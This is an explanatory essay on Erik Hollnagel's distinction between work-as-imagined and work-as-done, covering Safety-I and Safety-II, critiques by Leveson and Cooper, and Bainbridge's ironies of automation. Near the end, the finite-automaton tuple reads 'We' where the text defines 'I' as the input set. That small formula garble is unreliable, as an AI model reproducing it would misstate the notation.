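# Erik Hollnagel on work-as-imagined and work-as-done

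## What the two terms mean and where they came from

Work-as-imagined (WAI) and work-as-done (WAD) are terms from safety research. Work-as-imagined is how people think work is done or should be done. Work-as-done is how people actually do it. A hospital's written procedure for preparing an injection is work-as-imagined, and so is a manager's mental picture of nurses following it. What the nurses do on a short-staffed night is work-as-done. Safety specialists use the terms in aviation, health care and other fields where mistakes can be fatal.

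The terms are most closely associated with Erik Hollnagel, a Danish researcher who has worked on safety in a wide range of industries since the late 1980s. He explained in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Erik Hollnagel, PhD* (2019) that he came to health care after people at a Swedish university hospital contacted him about their risk and safety training. He did not invent the idea behind the distinction and does not claim to have.

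He is also one of the founders of resilience engineering, a school of safety research that took shape in the 2000s and studies how organisations keep working under expected and unexpected conditions. In *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) say it arose because workplaces had grown more complex, while most accident models still traced a bad outcome back through a chain of causes and effects. Resilience engineers hold that good and bad outcomes come about in basically the same way, so anyone who wants to understand failures should first find out how the work normally succeeds.

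The same white paper names two ideas of safety. Under Safety-I, an organisation is safe when as few things as possible go wrong, and under Safety-II, when as many things as possible go right. The two definitions are arithmetically close, since a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is a success rate of 9,999 in 10,000, but they come with different explanations of success. Under Safety-I, things go right because people work as imagined, so any departure is suspect. Under Safety-II, things go right because people adjust their work to the conditions they meet.

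Hollnagel's 2014 slides, *What does Work-As-Imagined (WAI) And Work-As-Done (WAD) Mean?*, also distinguish the sharp end from the blunt end. The sharp end is where people do the work, "here and now". The blunt end is "earlier and somewhere else", and consists of the managers, designers and regulators who shape the work without being present. The labels are relative, so a department head is at the blunt end for a ward nurse but at the sharp end for a ministry.

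### Three wordings of the definitions

Hollnagel has defined the terms several times in different words. In the 2014 slides, work-as-imagined is what "designers, managers, and authorities" believe "happens or should happen", and work-as-done is "what actually happens". This definition limits work-as-imagined to what people at the blunt end believe about other people's work.

In *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, an article for the air traffic safety magazine HindSight, Hollnagel (2017) extended work-as-imagined to anyone's assumptions, explicit or implicit, about how their own or others' work should be done, including those of controllers and nurses. The 2014 definition had also covered assumptions about how work happens, which the 2017 definition left out.

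Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) brought it back in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. Their definition, the fullest of the three, covers assumptions about how one's own and other people's work should be done and about "what others do". Their example is how the sharp end thinks of the blunt end, and vice versa. Just before giving this definition, however, they describe work-as-imagined more narrowly, as what people "are or were supposed to do".

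The definition of work-as-done has changed less. Since 2017 it has meant how something is actually done, "either in a specific case or routinely". Both parts are needed because a procedure may match how a job is usually done but not how it was done on a particular day. In the 2017 article, work-as-done refers to "(descriptions of)" how something is done. Anyone who studies work has to rely on what somebody saw or reported, and that account can also be wrong. The 2024 paper drops the parenthesis and adds that work-as-done "represents what ought to have been imagined", which makes the work the standard for judging what was imagined, though many managers would do the reverse.

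### A belief and a norm under one name

"Happens or should happen" combines a belief about what happens with a norm for what should happen. Only the belief can be true or false. People follow or break the norm, and it may be wise or foolish.

A case in HindSight's *More Views from Elsewhere* (2017), a collection of short accounts by health care staff, involves both a false belief about how work is done and a rule that staff break. The rule is that whoever requests a radiology procedure completes and signs the form. In the operating theatre, the surgeon who wants the image is usually scrubbed and sterile, so the anaesthetist often fills in the form and signs it. Radiology managers refused to believe that their own radiographers were accepting these forms. One morning in theatre would have corrected that belief, but staff would still have been breaking the rule, and the managers would still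 have had to choose between enforcing it and rewriting it.

So the statement that work-as-imagined never matches work-as-done contains two claims, one about how much people can know about work and one about how far they can specify it in advance. Evidence for the first does not automatically support the second, since a manager might know exactly how the forms get signed and still insist, for good reasons or bad, that surgeons sign them.

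The ambiguity also affects Hollnagel's complaint in the 2014 slides that accident investigators compare work-as-imagined with work-as-done and assume that work-as-imagined is correct. If investigators assume that people normally work by the book, they are making a factual mistake that observation can expose. If they think people should have worked by the book, they are applying a standard, and Hollnagel needs an argument about that standard to answer them. He has such arguments, but they do not follow from the definition alone.

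### One's own work and other people's

In the 2017 article, Hollnagel draws a further distinction, which he considers at least as important as the one between the two ends. Egocentric work-as-imagined is what people assume about their own work. In his example, a person starts an ordinary day with an idea of what to finish by evening and how to do it, knowing that the day may go differently. When it does, the person notices quickly and changes either the plan or the work, because the same person is planning and doing the work in the same place.

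Allocentric work-as-imagined is how people think of work that others do at another time and in another place. Hollnagel gave PSNet the everyday example of nurses in Australian studies who were supposed to take trolleys carrying computers and equipment everywhere. They could not take the trolleys into the rooms of patients in sterile conditions, so they found ways round the requirement. The people who set the requirement may not hear about the sterile rooms.

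Hollnagel's 2014 slides explain why such news is slow. They show the delay in getting information growing from minutes, hours or days to weeks, months and years as it moves from the workplace through work management, department management and executive management to the authorities. Information also goes out of date, so a regulator may be relying on a description that is no longer accurate. Hollnagel adds that work at the blunt end is often scattered across loosely connected activities that depend on many other people. On this account, people at the blunt end misjudge the work because of their position, and Hollnagel grants that they "undoubtedly do their best".

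Hollnagel wrote that egocentric differences, those between how people imagine their own work and how they do it, are "usually" easy to reconcile. The HindSight collection includes an exception. During resuscitation, practitioners, usually anaesthetists, almost always push too much air or oxygen into the patient's lungs. International guidelines warn against this, training is widespread, and anaesthetists know, when asked, that it harms patients. But according to Ken Spearpoint, the consultant nurse who contributed the account, they do not know that they are doing it at the time and do not ordinarily recognise it afterwards. This case is consistent with Hollnagel's "usually" but contradicts his later remark to PSNet that "we all know how our own work is done".

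### From Taylor to the French ergonomists

Hollnagel begins his account with scientific management, also called Taylorism, the programme that the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor set out in 1911. The 2014 slides summarise it in four steps. Managers analyse a task to find the most efficient way of doing it, select people whose abilities match it, train them to perform as specified, and use economic incentives to secure compliance. Hollnagel and Dekker add that the training should produce exactly the specified performance.

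Taylorism therefore contained both ideas. Taylor's followers studied work as it took place (work-as-done) to prescribe a better way of doing it (work-as-imagined). In Hollnagel's reading, they considered the prescribed way right and the existing practice wrong, meaning less effective. He finds the same attitude in modern quality management and in Lean, a method of cutting waste that developed in car manufacturing.

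The idea that workers' departures from the prescription might be useful came from a different source, the French analysis of work. Daniellou (2005), in *The French-speaking ergonomists' approach to work activity*, traces this analysis to two teams active just before and after the Second World War. They mainly studied how to test and train workers, and came to ergonomics indirectly. At the national railway company's laboratory, a researcher named Pacaud was examining how to rate and validate selection tests. This led her to observe railway work in the field, since a tester has to know a job well to judge whether somebody can do it.

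Hollnagel names *L'analyse du travail* (1955), by André Ombredane and Jean-Marie Faverge, as the origin. Eric Marsden, in his foreword to Le Coze and Journé's *Compliance and Initiative in the Production of Safety*, credits Faverge and Jacques Leplat with showing, from the 1950s on, how frontline workers actively make up for flaws in equipment and procedures. In a 1983 paper, Leplat and Jean-Michel Hoc established the vocabulary by defining the task as what there is to do and the activity as what a person does to carry it out. French ergonomists also speak of prescribed work and real work.

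Little of this reached ergonomists outside the French-speaking world. Daniellou remarks that colleagues abroad found French-speaking ergonomists hard to follow because their publications in English were inadequate. One English-language account did appear in 1988, a chapter on "francophone ergonomy" by Véronique De Keyser and two colleagues. Hollnagel and Dekker cite it for the distinction.

The English terms became common through resilience engineering. In October 2004 a group of safety researchers met at Söderköping in Sweden, and the meeting led to the 2006 book *Resilience Engineering*. Dekker wrote the chapter that summarizes their discussions, and Hollnagel cites that chapter as the record of the two terms' role in the beginnings of resilience engineering. Hollnagel's own writings on the subject include a 2012 paper for the German ergonomics society, *Why Work-as-Done is Not the Same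 as Work-as-Imagined*, followed by the slides, the HindSight article and the paper with Dekker.

Marsden says the distinction first appeared in the resilience engineering community, whereas Jean-Christophe Le Coze, in the opening chapter of the same book, treats the English terms as translations of the French ones. Both can be right if Marsden means the words and Le Coze means the idea. Braithwaite, Wears and Hollnagel (2016), in *Resilient Health Care, Volume 3*, give the distinction an older ancestry, invoking Plato, Kant and Alfred Korzybski's dictum that the map is not the territory. Korzybski's dictum is a helpful comparison, but the one with Kant is not, because they equate work-as-done with both the observable phenomenon and the thing-in-itself, which for Kant are opposites.

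"Imagined" is also a loose translation. Prescribed work is what somebody has laid down, usually in writing, while imagined work also includes everything people merely suppose. The wider word lets Hollnagel discuss beliefs that no procedure contains, but it puts rulebooks and hunches under one heading.

### Four varieties of work

Steven Shorrock, a psychologist and human factors specialist who works in European air traffic management, uses four terms where Hollnagel uses two. Work-as-prescribed is what the rules and procedures lay down, and work-as-disclosed is what people tell others about their work. He narrows work-as-imagined to what people have in their heads and leaves work-as-done unchanged. In a 2016 post quoted in Hodges' Model's *Fallacies of Work as Imagined* (2019), he says the observation that people's ideas of work differ from the work itself dates from the 1950s.

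The HindSight collection applies the scheme to one task, using a surgical laser. The prescription is a laser protection policy. It is normally written when the hospital buys the laser, by a supervisor from a distant site who does not know local practice, and never updated. The supervisor imagines the team following the policy to the letter. The team actually works around it wherever it is impractical. When the supervisor visits, the team discloses that everyone follows all the rules.

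In this case, three of the four agree: the supervisor's belief, the policy and the team's account of the work. Only the work itself differs. Two terms are enough to describe the supervisor's mistake, but the four together also explain why it lasts. The only check on the supervisor's belief is a conversation in which the team recites the policy. Craig McIlhenny, the surgeon who supplied the case, adds that the hospital would hold the team to the same defunct rules after an accident, so the team has good reason to keep reciting them.

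The way work is prescribed can also differ from the way people imagine it. Carl Horsley, an intensive care doctor, counted 2,184 policies, procedures and guidelines in his organisation. Of these, 28% were out of date, and nearly 19% had been opened fewer than five times, even counting the people who wrote them. A document that hardly anyone has read is unlikely to shape how anybody imagines the work. According to Horsley, organisations often write such documents to satisfy outside agencies, and may use them to protect themselves after an incident.

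Hollnagel's two terms already cover part of this. His phrase "explicit or implicit" allows written prescriptions to count among the assumptions. Disclosure is harder to fit in, because what the laser team tells its visitor is neither what the team imagines nor what it does. A researcher who asks people about their work may get the same kind of account. The parenthesis in the 2017 definition therefore matters, because a description of work-as-done that rests on interviews alone may be work-as-disclosed.

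In *Mind the Gap*, Shorrock (2021) expands the four terms to ten, adding work as instructed, observed, simulated, measured, analysed and judged. Each marks a place where a version of the work can differ from the work itself, and an auditor or a simulator designer may need a term that others can ignore.

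## Why Hollnagel holds that the gap is normal and necessary

Hollnagel makes two claims about the gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done. Some gap will always exist, and work succeeds only because people make the adjustments that create it. He argues for these claims across several texts, and the argument comes down to five premises:

1. Nobody can prescribe work completely without knowing the conditions in which people will do it.
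2. Many workplaces change before anyone can finish describing them, so the descriptions stay incomplete.
3. People who plan work from a distance get their information late, when part of it is already out of date.
4. People at work have limited time and resources, so they adjust what they do, and their adjustments are approximate.
5. The same kinds of adjustment lie behind both successes and failures.

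Premises 1 to 3 support the claim that a gap is inevitable, and premises 4 and 5 the claim that work depends on variability.

In his PSNet interview, Hollnagel talked about nurses who had to take their trolleys everywhere but could not take them into sterile rooms. He did not describe their workarounds, but a nurse might leave the trolley in the corridor, copy the patient's details onto paper, go in, and type up the observations afterwards.

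### Why some gap is inevitable

Anyone who imagines how work should be done also imagines the conditions in which it is supposed to happen, which Hollnagel calls the "World-as-Imagined". In his 2014 slides, he listed what designers take for granted: inputs are regular and predictable, resources match demands, working conditions stay within normal limits, and other people behave as prescribed. If all this were true, nobody would need to adjust anything. Whoever required the trolleys, for example, assumed that a trolley could enter every room in the hospital.

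The obvious fix is to write an exception for sterile rooms, which would help but would rest on further assumptions, for example that the corridor has space for a trolley. Hollnagel concludes that precise prescription is impossible "in practice as well as in principle". The claim about practice is easy to accept, but the claim about principle is harder because he allows that makers of chips and pharmaceuticals can come close. Small discrepancies are so expensive for them that they pay to keep conditions nearly constant, provided the return justifies the expense. This suggests that the obstacle to precise prescription elsewhere is more a matter of cost and feasibility than of logic.

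Hollnagel calls a system intractable when people only partly know how it works, a description of it needs many details, and it changes before they can complete the description. Hollnagel and colleagues say that health care is often like this. For example, a ward might turn an ordinary room into a sterile one overnight, long before anyone revises the rule about trolleys. Clinicians also often cannot postpone treatment when conditions are bad, whereas an airline can cancel a flight.

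It is unclear whether Hollnagel considers aviation a tractable system, one in which people need to adjust only a little. In the 2015 white paper, he and his colleagues classed it as tractable, along with mining and manufacturing. Two years later he named it among the industries where nearly constant conditions are unattainable and "perhaps even undesirable". The classification matters because his sharpest critic relies heavily on aviation.

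Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT who has worked in safety engineering for forty years, rejects the idea of intractability almost entirely in *Safety III* (2020). She points out that engineers could not build or operate an aeroplane if they did not understand how it worked, and that companies specify roles, responsibilities and authority in great detail. Even emergency management after a natural disaster, one of Hollnagel's examples of an intractable system, depends on supplies, communication channels and trained workers arranged beforehand.

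All this is true, but even a detailed specification is incomplete. A hospital can specify exactly who is responsible for a patient's record without telling the nurse what to do at the door of a sterile room. Leveson's better objection is that if the engineers who designed a dangerous system cannot understand it, an operator has little chance of reacting correctly when something unexpected happens. Gaps in what designers and managers know do not mean that the people doing the work know everything. A nurse who knows about the problem at the door may not know why managers wanted the computer at the bedside.

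A complete prescription might also be useless. Hollnagel and colleagues mention clinical guidelines on common complaints such as headache or asthma that run to fifty pages or more, and health systems with over 2,000 policies technically in operation. An emergency doctor who read and applied the whole guideline for every such patient would have almost no time left for treatment, and staff who used all the policies continuously would bring the system to a halt. Guideline writers presumably don't expect this, but the examples show that longer prescriptions leave less time for the work itself, though they are no argument against a one-page checklist.

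Distance makes planning harder still, because information arrives late and then goes out of date. Hollnagel illustrates this decay by asking how long it takes for half of what people know to become obsolete, but he cites no measurements, so the slide doesn't show how big the problem is. According to the slides, people at both ends make decisions quickly, but the consequences are short-lived at the sharp end, where people have good chances to detect and correct errors, and last longer at the blunt end, where those chances are few. The nurse finds out in seconds that the trolley cannot go in, while the managers may find out months later from an audit, by which time the ward may have different trolleys.

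These premises establish that there will be some gap, but not how large it must be. The part that comes from delay can shrink if information travels faster.

### Why work needs the adjustments

Even with a perfect description of the work, people would be short of time. Hollnagel's efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, or ETTO, is the principle that people and organisations practically always have to divide their time and effort between preparing an activity and doing it. He says that someone who spends too long thinking may have too little time left to act, and someone who acts too soon may do the wrong thing. Managers make the same trade-off. Hollnagel and colleagues say that managers and regulators count the few events that go wrong partly because that is much simpler than counting the many that do not. Hollnagel also told PSNet that people have to be thorough now to be efficient later.

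ETTO explains only part of the trolley example. The nurse leaves the trolley outside because two requirements conflict (Hollnagel mentioned "contradictory regulations"), and would have to break one of them even with unlimited time. The trade-off comes afterwards, when the nurse decides how to copy the details. Checking every figure against the screen is more thorough than copying once but takes longer, so on a busy shift the nurse will probably copy once.

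Hollnagel calls such adjustments approximate, because the shortage that makes people adjust also keeps them from adjusting perfectly. He and his colleagues add that the approximations are good enough under most conditions. Leveson asks how this differs from ordinary feedback control, in which a controller compares the state of a process with a goal and corrects the difference. One answer is that a controller needs a signal, and if the nurse miscopies a dose, there may be nothing in the sterile room to reveal the error.

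The last premise, held by resilience engineers, is that successes and failures come about in basically the same way. Hollnagel's reason, as he told PSNet, is that people involved in a failure were doing what they thought was right with the information, time and resources they had, just as they do when things go well. Hollnagel and colleagues argue that something that goes wrong will usually have gone right many times before, and that failures come more often from combinations of ordinary variations than from distinct malfunctions. For example, two nurses working from paper on the same evening might pick up each other's notes, even though each is doing what worked the day before.

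Hollnagel and colleagues conclude that variability is "both normal and necessary". They argue that trying to achieve safety by constraining it is counterproductive because the constraints will also get in the way of good outcomes. For instance, a hospital that banned nurses' paper notes might leave them relying on memory.

Their figure of 9,999 successes in 10,000 supports this argument less than it seems to. They chose it as an illustration, and put the real failure rate for hospitalised patients at a few per cent, or up to 10% depending on the counting method, which would mean as many as 1,000 failures in 10,000. Hollnagel uses the same figure to raise a different question. People commonly hold humans responsible for 80–90% of failures, so he asks whether humans are also responsible for 80–90% of the successes. The question is fair, but a success rate doesn't show why the work succeeds.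 The nurses may succeed because they adjust well, because they mostly follow procedure, or because most patients can tolerate a small mistake.

### Necessary does not mean harmless

Even if work needs some variability, a particular variation may be unnecessary or unsafe. The hospital needs its nurses to find some way of working without the trolley, but not necessarily this one. Hollnagel wrote in the 2017 article that the gap "may or may not be problematic" and recommended keeping variability "within acceptable limits". Hollnagel and Clay-Williams value the two terms for letting people consider the difference without insisting that one side is right and the other wrong. Hollnagel's list of kinds of non-compliance includes short-cuts that people take for purely personal goals. Hollnagel and colleagues trace many adverse outcomes to an accumulation of short-cuts combined with poor supervision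 or poor identification of hazards.

Other statements are harder to reconcile with this. Hollnagel and colleagues write, without exception, that "safety cannot be managed by imposing constraints on normal work", but keeping variability within acceptable limits is a constraint on normal work. Critics mostly attack the unqualified version of his position.

### What people can learn from success

Leveson accepts more of the argument than her tone suggests. She says that nobody would argue against letting operators vary their performance, and that engineers count on operators not to follow procedures blindly. But she disputes how much anyone can learn from things going right.

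First, she cannot find a definition of "going right". A chemical plant can meet its daily quota while polluting its surroundings, so more successes need not mean fewer accidents. If "going right" only means that no accident happens, then Hollnagel's statement that things going right matters more than things not going wrong is empty. Hollnagel and colleagues partly answer this by defining Safety-II by the number of "intended and acceptable outcomes", since few people would accept a quota met by poisoning the neighbours. But someone must then decide what is unacceptable before counting the successes. Safety engineers already do this when they define hazards, the states of a system that can lead to losses.

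Leveson also denies that successes and failures happen in the same way. A car stops safely when the driver brakes in time and crashes when the driver doesn't, and an investigator needs to know why the driver failed to brake in time. She considers variability a safety problem only when it takes behaviour outside safe boundaries.

In *Safety-III*, a later paper on health care, Leveson describes a real case that supports both sides' arguments. A nurse did not give a patient a required medication before surgery, and the patient was harmed. The nurse had never given it in similar cases, and leaving it out had done no harm. This time the procedure was new and the patient needed the drug, but nobody had told the nurse. The usual handover between doctor and nurse did not cover it, the electronic record did not specify who was responsible, and everyone involved thought somebody else was giving it.

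The nurse's case illustrates Hollnagel's last premise well. The nurse did the same thing as before, and it failed because the conditions had changed. Anyone who had studied only the earlier successes would have concluded that the omission was safe. The same way of working can produce both outcomes, and investigators still have to find out what was different when it failed.

Leveson thinks that most major accidents result from the overconfidence that comes with success. People skip a step, nothing bad happens, and they assume that skipping it is safe. But they have learned little from this. If the nurse's paper notes cause harm once in 10,000 uses, and each use is independent, the chance of a hundred harmless uses in a row is about 99%. If the notes are ten times as dangerous, the chance is still about 90%, so the nurse could not tell from experience which risk is the real one.

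Hollnagel and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They tell organisations to remain sensitive to the possibility of failure and to counteract confirmation bias and excessive optimism. They also want people to study how work succeeds rather than count how often it does. Somebody who watched the nurse copying figures by hand could notice that a slip was possible before one hurt anyone, but only if they were looking for ways the work could go wrong, much as a hazard analyst does.

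Leveson takes a middle position on procedures. Pilots sometimes have twenty seconds to prevent a crash and cannot reason from first principles, so they need procedures, along with training in when to use them and when not to. In Hollnagel's terms, such a procedure is thoroughness that somebody has supplied in advance. Leveson also defends some constraints that occasionally do harm. For example, she supports locked cockpit doors because they keep attackers out, even though a Germanwings copilot locked the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain.

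She adds that people can adapt only if the system lets them see that something is wrong, get accurate information in time, and act on it. At the Fukushima nuclear plant, highly trained operators tried to respond, but the tsunami had flooded the electrical equipment they needed. Unlike the nurse with the trolley, who can see the obstacle, the nurse who left out the medication had no sign that anything was wrong, so being willing to adjust would not have helped.

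Leveson also makes the broader charge that Safety-I is a straw man. In forty years she has not come across an industry that approaches safety as Hollnagel describes, though she allows that the description may fit some workplace safety. Engineers analyse hazards in advance, and hospitals sterilise equipment without waiting for infections. The definition in the white paper partly supports her. Hollnagel and colleagues call Safety-I reactive, but they include responses to unacceptable risks, which are harms that have not happened yet. Their contrast between Safety-I and Safety-II is therefore a poor guide to what safety engineers do. But the five premises do not depend on that contrast, because planners can lack information and nurses can lack time regardless of what engineers believe about safety.

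### Evidence and constraints

Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, found no peer-reviewed empirical evidence that any of this reduces injuries. His target is a wider "New View" that includes Dekker's "Safety Differently", so not everything he criticizes is Hollnagel's. The missing evidence matters most for the claim about variability. Any observer can check that people adjust their work, but testing the prediction that restricting their adjustments makes results worse would require comparing workplaces that restrict them with workplaces that do not.

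Cooper also uses high success rates to argue that attention to failure is worthwhile. Of roughly 125 million American workers in 2019, 5,333 suffered a fatal injury. If only 99.9% had come through unharmed, 125,000 could have died.

Hollnagel also notes that specialists in task analysis and training design have recognised the difference between imagined and actual work since the 1960s. He does not claim that the distinction is new, and its long recognition is, if anything, evidence that the difference is real.

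Cooper's example of deep-sea fishing is more damaging. Skippers decide alone and keep fishing as conditions grow more dangerous, and Cooper cites research in which fatal incident rates halved where the industry had formal safety structures. He calls the skippers' behaviour "pure RE [resilience engineering] philosophy in action". That is unfair to Hollnagel, who wants variability kept within limits. But the skippers do seem to be making the kind of trade-off that ETTO describes, with fatal results, and formal safety structures appear to have helped.

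Hollnagel can reply that he does not propose to abandon such constraints. He and his colleagues call Safety-I and Safety-II complementary and want to combine them. They grant that most adverse events are relatively simple, or can be treated as simple without serious consequences, so familiar methods are enough. This position allows for locked cockpit doors and rules for fishing boats, and reserves Safety-II for a growing number of cases that they think those methods cannot handle. It also means that their sentence about constraints needs a qualification.

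Leveson complains that Hollnagel spends 200 pages tearing down successful practices and then suggests keeping them. She adds that if Safety-I is as expensive as he says, doing both Safety-I and Safety-II would be prohibitive. Hollnagel and colleagues respond to the cost objection by calling Safety-II an investment in productivity that improves everyday work even if no accident would have happened. This claim is also a prediction, so Cooper's demand for evidence applies to it too.

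## What Hollnagel would do about the gap in procedures, design and automation

Nobody can close the gap completely, but managers still have to respond to it. Hollnagel sets out three responses on the last of his 2014 slides. Managers can change the work to match what they imagined, change what they imagined to match the work, or keep adjusting each to the other. He recommends the third, which he calls realigning.

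### Three responses

According to the slides, changing the work is tempting because the imagined version looks clear and telling other people to work differently is easier than revising one's own ideas. *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) describes an extreme example. After American fighter jets shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, headquarters in Europe sent out rules several inches thick to "absolutely guarantee" that this would never happen again.

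In his 2017 article, Hollnagel argues against this response by criticising the Zero Accident Vision, whose supporters believe that all accidents are preventable, if not now then eventually. He objects to its insistence on "simple and non-negotiable standards", which he takes to mean that somebody can define and enforce one set of standards that guarantees perfect work. No such set exists if nobody can prescribe work completely.

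Supporters of the vision could be making a weaker claim. A rule that electricians always cut the power before opening a cabinet is simple and non-negotiable, and it leaves the rest of the job to the electrician. Supporters can also believe that every accident is preventable without relying on rules to prevent them all, since extra staff and better equipment prevent accidents too. Hollnagel's criticism works best against managers who respond to every accident by repeating the rule that somebody broke.

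The opposite response is to rewrite the official picture so that it matches the work. The slides call this difficult because the work is hard to grasp and always changing, and because the rewriting threatens the people in charge. These difficulties don't make it wrong. The 2017 article also objects that the work is "a moving target". Another objection, which Hollnagel does not make, is that copying current practice also copies its mistakes. Guidelines that matched what anaesthetists do during resuscitation would include over-ventilating patients.

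To realign work-as-imagined with work-as-done, the slides recommend correcting what people imagine by getting faster and better information about the work. They also recommend changing the work by encouraging mindfulness and making informal communication easier. Hollnagel gave PSNet an example from a Swedish pilot study, in which staff met briefly every day to talk about their work in general instead of what had gone wrong. The researchers gave them a structure for holding and recording these conversations. Hollnagel conceded that nobody could measure the return within two weeks or two months, but he was "sure" that patients would become healthier. He gave no results, so the example shows only that such meetings are feasible.

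### Who sets the limits on variability

Managers who realign still have to decide how much variation to accept. Hollnagel's 2017 advice to keep variability within acceptable limits was already hard to reconcile with the white paper's rejection of constraints. Hollnagel and Dekker repeated the advice in 2024 but added that managers should not use "constraints and compliance". This seems to make the conflict worse, because managers can hardly limit variability if they may not enforce the limits.

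Part of the conflict disappears on a closer reading. The 2017 advice is to understand "what determines how work is done" and to manage that, which means managing conditions more than behaviour. If a hospital put a computer in every sterile room, nurses would have no reason to copy figures onto paper, and their methods would become more alike without a new rule. Hollnagel's slides list other conditions that an organisation can provide, such as working equipment, spare time, spare staff capacity and reserves of materials. Hollnagel and colleagues also suggest dampening variability that may lead to harm and amplifying variability that may lead to good results. They want managers to manage variability "rather than just constraining it", which still allows some constraint.

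Good conditions do not always remove the need to demand compliance. If a nurse kept using paper out of habit after the computer arrived, somebody would have to decide whether this mattered and, if it did, tell the nurse to stop. Equipment can also constrain people more tightly than rules do, as when a pump blocks any dose above a maximum. Hollnagel and Dekker presumably mean something narrower by "constraints", perhaps rules that make people behave like machines, but they don't define the word.

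Hollnagel writes even less about who sets the limits. The white paper says that studying actual work challenges traditional managerial authority, but it doesn't say who should have that authority instead. Hollnagel and Dekker end their paper with questions to put to workers, including "What are the obstacles we're putting in your way". Managers and designers would learn from the answers, but they would still make the decisions. Leveson derives her safe boundaries from an analysis of hazards, which workers and managers can inspect and dispute, whereas Hollnagel names no comparable source for his limits.

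### Bainbridge's ironies

The 2024 paper extends the argument of Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which examined what happens to the operators of industrial plants and aircraft when computers take over most of the control. A designer who considers operators unreliable may try to remove them, but leaves them every task the designer cannot work out how to automate. The operators must also watch the computer, even though the designer installed it because it does the job better than they do.

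Operators who take over in an emergency need practised skills, but automation has taken away their practice. Monitoring is also hard, because even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can be used to monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely have to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

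Hollnagel and Dekker define an irony as a solution that makes a problem bigger, and credit the definition to Bainbridge. Bainbridge defines it more broadly, as a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one might expect. Hollnagel and Dekker also leave out one of Bainbridge's ironies, that designers' errors can be a major source of operating problems. This is odd because that irony would have helped their case, since replacing a fallible operator with automation means relying more on a fallible designer.

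Hollnagel and Dekker apply the idea to training, procedures and design as well as automation. They argue that all four remedies rest on a comparison between people and machines that goes back to Paul Fitts, a pioneer of human factors engineering. In 1951 Fitts proposed asking which functions people should perform and which machines should. People look variable and unreliable when judged as machines, so engineers try to reduce their variability. Hollnagel and Dekker reply that without this variability "no system would be able to function".

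Bainbridge was more selective about relying on human adjustment. However valuable it is elsewhere in the plant, it is no help when a process can fail within a few seconds. Such a process needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

### Procedures

Bainbridge also found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence. Hollnagel and Dekker make a similar point about organisations that treat their procedures as complete and correct. They argue that in an unusual situation, breaking a procedure can be safer than following it, because the procedure was not written for that situation.

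They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two fatal accidents. Boeing insisted that pilots who flew earlier 737s needed no training to fly it. Software meant to reduce the differences between the models could take over and push the nose down. Boeing did not tell pilots about this software when the aircraft entered service, so they could not prepare for what it might do.

This case supports the argument that a plan can be dangerous when it omits something important, but not the argument that human variability rescues people. Hollnagel and Dekker themselves write that the pilots "didn't stand much of a chance". The pilots lacked information and training that Boeing could have supplied in advance.

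Dekker's 2003 paper describes cases that bear more directly on procedures. In the 1949 Mann Gulch fire in the United States, the firefighters who died were those who obeyed the instruction to carry their tools everywhere. In 1998, the crew of a passenger aircraft near Halifax, Nova Scotia, found smoke in the cockpit. The co-pilot wanted to descend rapidly and suggested dumping fuel early, but the captain insisted on working through the checklists. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 229 people on board. Dekker grants that the crew could not have known how badly the aircraft was damaged or whether a faster landing would work.

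He calls this a double bind, in which people may be blamed for rigidity if they stick to a procedure that turns out not to fit, and for disobedience if their adaptation fails. Pressure to comply makes this worse. Pilots under such pressure will want more evidence before they depart from a checklist, and they may not have time to collect it.

Dekker also warns against drawing conclusions from accidents alone. Safe work may contain as many departures from procedure as work that ends in disaster, so finding a violation before a crash does little to show that the violation caused it. The same caution applies to Mann Gulch. To show that breaking rules is safer in emergencies, researchers would also have to count the emergencies in which people broke a rule and died.

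He recommends that organisations monitor the gap and train people to judge when and how to adapt. One technique is "controlled shedding", in which an airline decides which tasks overloaded pilots should drop first and trains them accordingly. This is the most concrete answer in any of these texts to how to limit variability without simply demanding compliance, though it is itself a procedure, set by the airline, for departing from procedures.

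### Design

Hollnagel likes the description of design as "telling stories about the future", which he credits to the safety researcher David Woods. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that if designers misjudge the working conditions, the new equipment increases the need for adjustment.

Their evidence comes from *Adapting to new technology in the operating room* (Cook and Woods, 1996), a study of a new computer system for monitoring patients during heart surgery. Cook and Woods followed 22 anaesthesia procedures, most with the patient on cardiopulmonary bypass, in which a machine does the work of the heart and lungs. The system created extra mental and physical work, which tended to fall at the busiest moments. Staff adapted both the system and how they worked.

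Hollnagel and Dekker describe how the teams prepared the monitor before each operation. Technicians plugged in the cables, labelled the channels and set the pressure sensors to zero, mechanically and electronically. They then assigned the channels to a window with fixed scales and called it up on the screen. Without this preparation the team could not follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Staff came to call this the "normal" screen, although they had to rebuild it every time.

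The monitor gave the teams more to adjust, so they developed a fixed routine and carried it out before the operation to leave themselves less to improvise during bypass. Hollnagel and Dekker claim that constraining people through training or design increases performance variability. This confuses how much people need to adjust with how much their performance varies. The teams needed to adjust more, but their routine probably made their performance steadier.

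An obvious repair in this case would be to have the monitor start on the team's "normal" screen. The designers would then change what they had imagined to match the work. Hollnagel rejects that as a general solution, but here it would save a lot of trouble, at least until the work changed again.

### Automation

To explain why people and automated systems misunderstand each other, Hollnagel and Dekker use the finite automaton, a model from computer science. A finite automaton has a limited number of internal states and responds to each input by fixed rules. They write it as

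A = (*We*, O, S, λ, δ)

Here *I* is the set of inputs, *O* the set of outputs and *S* the set of states. The rule λ: *S* × *I* → *S* takes the current state and an input and gives the next state. The rule δ: *S* × *I* → *O* takes the same pair and gives the output.

A simple infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a vein, might have two states, stopped and running. If a nurse presses "start" on a stopped pump, λ(stopped, start) = running, and δ(stopped, start) = a light that shows the pump is working. If the pump is already running, λ(running, start) = running, so the same button changes nothing. The nurse therefore has to know the pump's state to know what the button will do.

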